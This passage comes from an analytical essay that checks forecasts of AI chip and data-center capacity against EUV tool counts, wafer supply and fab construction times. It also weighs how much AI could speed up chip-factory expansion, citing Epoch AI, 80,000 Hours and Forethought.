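The forecast passes this test more easily than that suggests, because 30 of the 373 gigawatts already existed. Making the other 343 or so would take 39 to 44% of the EUV tools' time. ASML's July plans could also bring the fleet to 730 or more tools by the end of 2030. The number of EUV tools alone probably doesn't rule out 373 gigawatts, and it may allow more.

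However, the test covers only one stage. At Rubin's ratios, making 73 gigawatts of chips a year would take about a million DRAM wafers a month and about 335,000 N3 wafers a month, nearly twice the N3 capacity reported for late 2026. Later chips will need different amounts, and some will use N2. But TSMC and the memory makers would still need the buildings and other machines for this much production, and Europe 2031 doesn't calculate whether they will have them.

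Europe 2031's agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence that the number is right, because it took its starting point from the AI Futures Project and its EUV figures from Patel. If either source is wrong, Europe 2031 is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

The AI Futures Project has cut its forecast for 2030 by 31%, from the 435 gigawatts it forecast in 2025 to 300 gigawatts. Yet AI data centers were drawing about twice as much power by the end of 2025 as Dean had forecast. To get from a higher starting point to a lower 2030 figure, the group now assumes that growth will slow much more sharply.

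Europe 2031 also describes a case in which extra data center capacity adds no running GPUs worldwide. In its main scenario, Europe has about 21 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2031, or about 5% of the world total. A more ambitious policy would raise that share to 15%, or roughly 56 gigawatts. Europe 2031 predicts that the world total would stay the same, because chip factories already run close to their limits. The extra European sites would use chips that would otherwise have gone mostly to the United States.

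That conclusion holds as long as other countries have enough powered sites. If many American projects were late, a finished site in Europe could get chips running sooner. Europe 2031 allows for this but treats the size of the effect as unknown.

### If AI speeds up chip factories

All these forecasts assume that people build factories at roughly today's speed. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States guesses that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%.

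That is a 20 to 30% increase in the growth rate, but the gain in capacity is much smaller at first. After three years, capacity would be about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been at the low end (1.168³ ÷ 1.14³ = 1.08), and 11% higher at the high end.

| After | Extra capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2–4% |
| 3 years | 8–11% |
| 5 years | 13–20% |
| 10 years | 27–44% |

The engineer describes the 20 to 30% as a judgment based on several years of work in fabs. It isn't calculated from the time each step would save. In the engineer's account, AI could improve construction schedules and save three to six months on a fab that takes 18 to 38 months to build, though concrete would still need about a month to harden. AI could also find the causes of defects faster, but engineers would still have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to see whether a fix works, and one run can take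 months.

If every project finishes a few months earlier, the industry reaches each level of capacity that much sooner. At 14% growth a year, a three-month lead adds 3.3% to capacity and a six-month lead adds 6.8%. To reach the guessed 8 to 11% after three years, the industry would have to be seven to ten months ahead. Faster construction could provide much of this lead, and a faster ramp-up some of the rest. But many of the fabs that will open in the next three years are already partly built, so AI could save less time on them. The guess for three years therefore looks reasonable or slightly high.

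The estimate could easily be too low over ten years, because AI might also let the same number of experienced people run more projects at a time. The engineer says much more about speeding up individual projects than about running more of them.

The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV tools as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in another. The annual figure is right, and the quarterly one would mean 260 a year. The error doesn't change the 20 to 30% guess, because the engineer didn't derive it from the number of tools. But lithography is central to the argument, so a fourfold error there makes the guess harder to rely on.

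Ordinary expansion may already be faster than the engineer's accelerated case. The deliveries ASML has discussed for 2027 and 2028 would increase the number of EUV tools by 23 to 28% a year. The 14% baseline, from the industry association SEMI, is therefore probably too low for the newest processes in those years, although tools aren't the same as finished capacity and the baseline covers all processes at 7 nanometers and below.

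The engineer's estimate is also a poor guide to the number of GPUs, because capacity forecasts of this kind normally count wafers. AI might do more to improve each wafer's output than to increase the number of wafers. For example, raising the share of working dies from 70% to 77% would add about as many working dies as the whole three-year gain in capacity. But a mature process with few defects has less room to improve.

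The engineer thinks robots would add very little, because machines already carry wafers around an advanced fab and people mainly do repairs and maintenance. A company can also train new technicians in two months to two years, which is faster than building a fab. This is a good argument about work inside a finished fab, but it is weaker for construction sites and for suppliers such as Zeiss, where skilled manual work limits output. Even there, the engineer expects robots to need long testing before anyone trusts them with the work.

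### Slower and much faster growth

The engineer also cites Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to lead times. If OpenAI's computing resources kept growing 2.2 times a year, they would go from $15 billion to $1 trillion by around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035.

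Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last project would take only about two years longer than the first. The total delay is five years because the extra time from each project adds up. A company waits to see what one investment earns before deciding on the next, and each round takes longer than the one before.

This estimate is about how fast one company can add computing resources, so it isn't direct evidence about fabs. OpenAI also shows no sign of the slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI, its data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It could triple each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which the industry as a whole can't do.

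Other estimates allow for much faster growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* claims that AI chip production doubles roughly every year. It then supposes that a chip costing $2 an hour to run could do the work of a skilled office worker and earn $20 or even $200 an hour. In that case, companies would invest trillions of dollars in making more chips.

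The starting claim confuses the number of chips with computing power. In the first nine months of 2025, accelerator shipments grew by about a quarter, while their computing power nearly tripled. If the number of AI workers depends on computing power, it is cautious to assume that number will double every year.

The incentive would be strong. A gigawatt of Rubin systems has about 350,000 GPUs. Running all the time at $20 an hour each, they would earn $61 billion a year, more than the whole gigawatt costs to build. At today's rental prices, they would earn about $10 billion a year.

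Such profits wouldn't produce chips quickly. EUV tools were already worth far more to AI companies than their price, yet ASML still expanded slowly. Much higher profits would deal with suppliers' doubts about demand and let them all expand at the same time. They could also pay for round-the-clock shifts and spare factories, but new fabs would still take years to reach full output.

To have twice the normal capacity after three years, the industry would have to grow about 44% a year instead of 14%. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from existing fabs and projects already under way. Over ten years, 22% a year would be enough. The 80,000 Hours argument is therefore much more convincing for the mid-2030s than for 2029.

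Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology and more chip production. Better software needs no new chips. The other two start more gradually, but Forethought thinks they could eventually become very fast. It also thinks each of the three could drive accelerating progress by itself.

The two hardware loops both improve chip technology, but one takes several years longer than the other. A better chip design can use existing fabs, so it spreads as fast as designers can finish it and TSMC can make it. A better lithography machine depends on ASML's suppliers, and using it fully may require a new fab.

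Forethought estimates that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. Effective compute counts better software as well as more and better chips, so most of this increase wouldn't have to come from extra GPUs. The estimate also describes how far growth might go without saying when. At the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, 20 orders of magnitude would take 50 years. A forecaster can't use this ceiling to predict how many GPUs will be running in 2029 without also estimating how quickly AI could shorten each step of building fabs and their machines.
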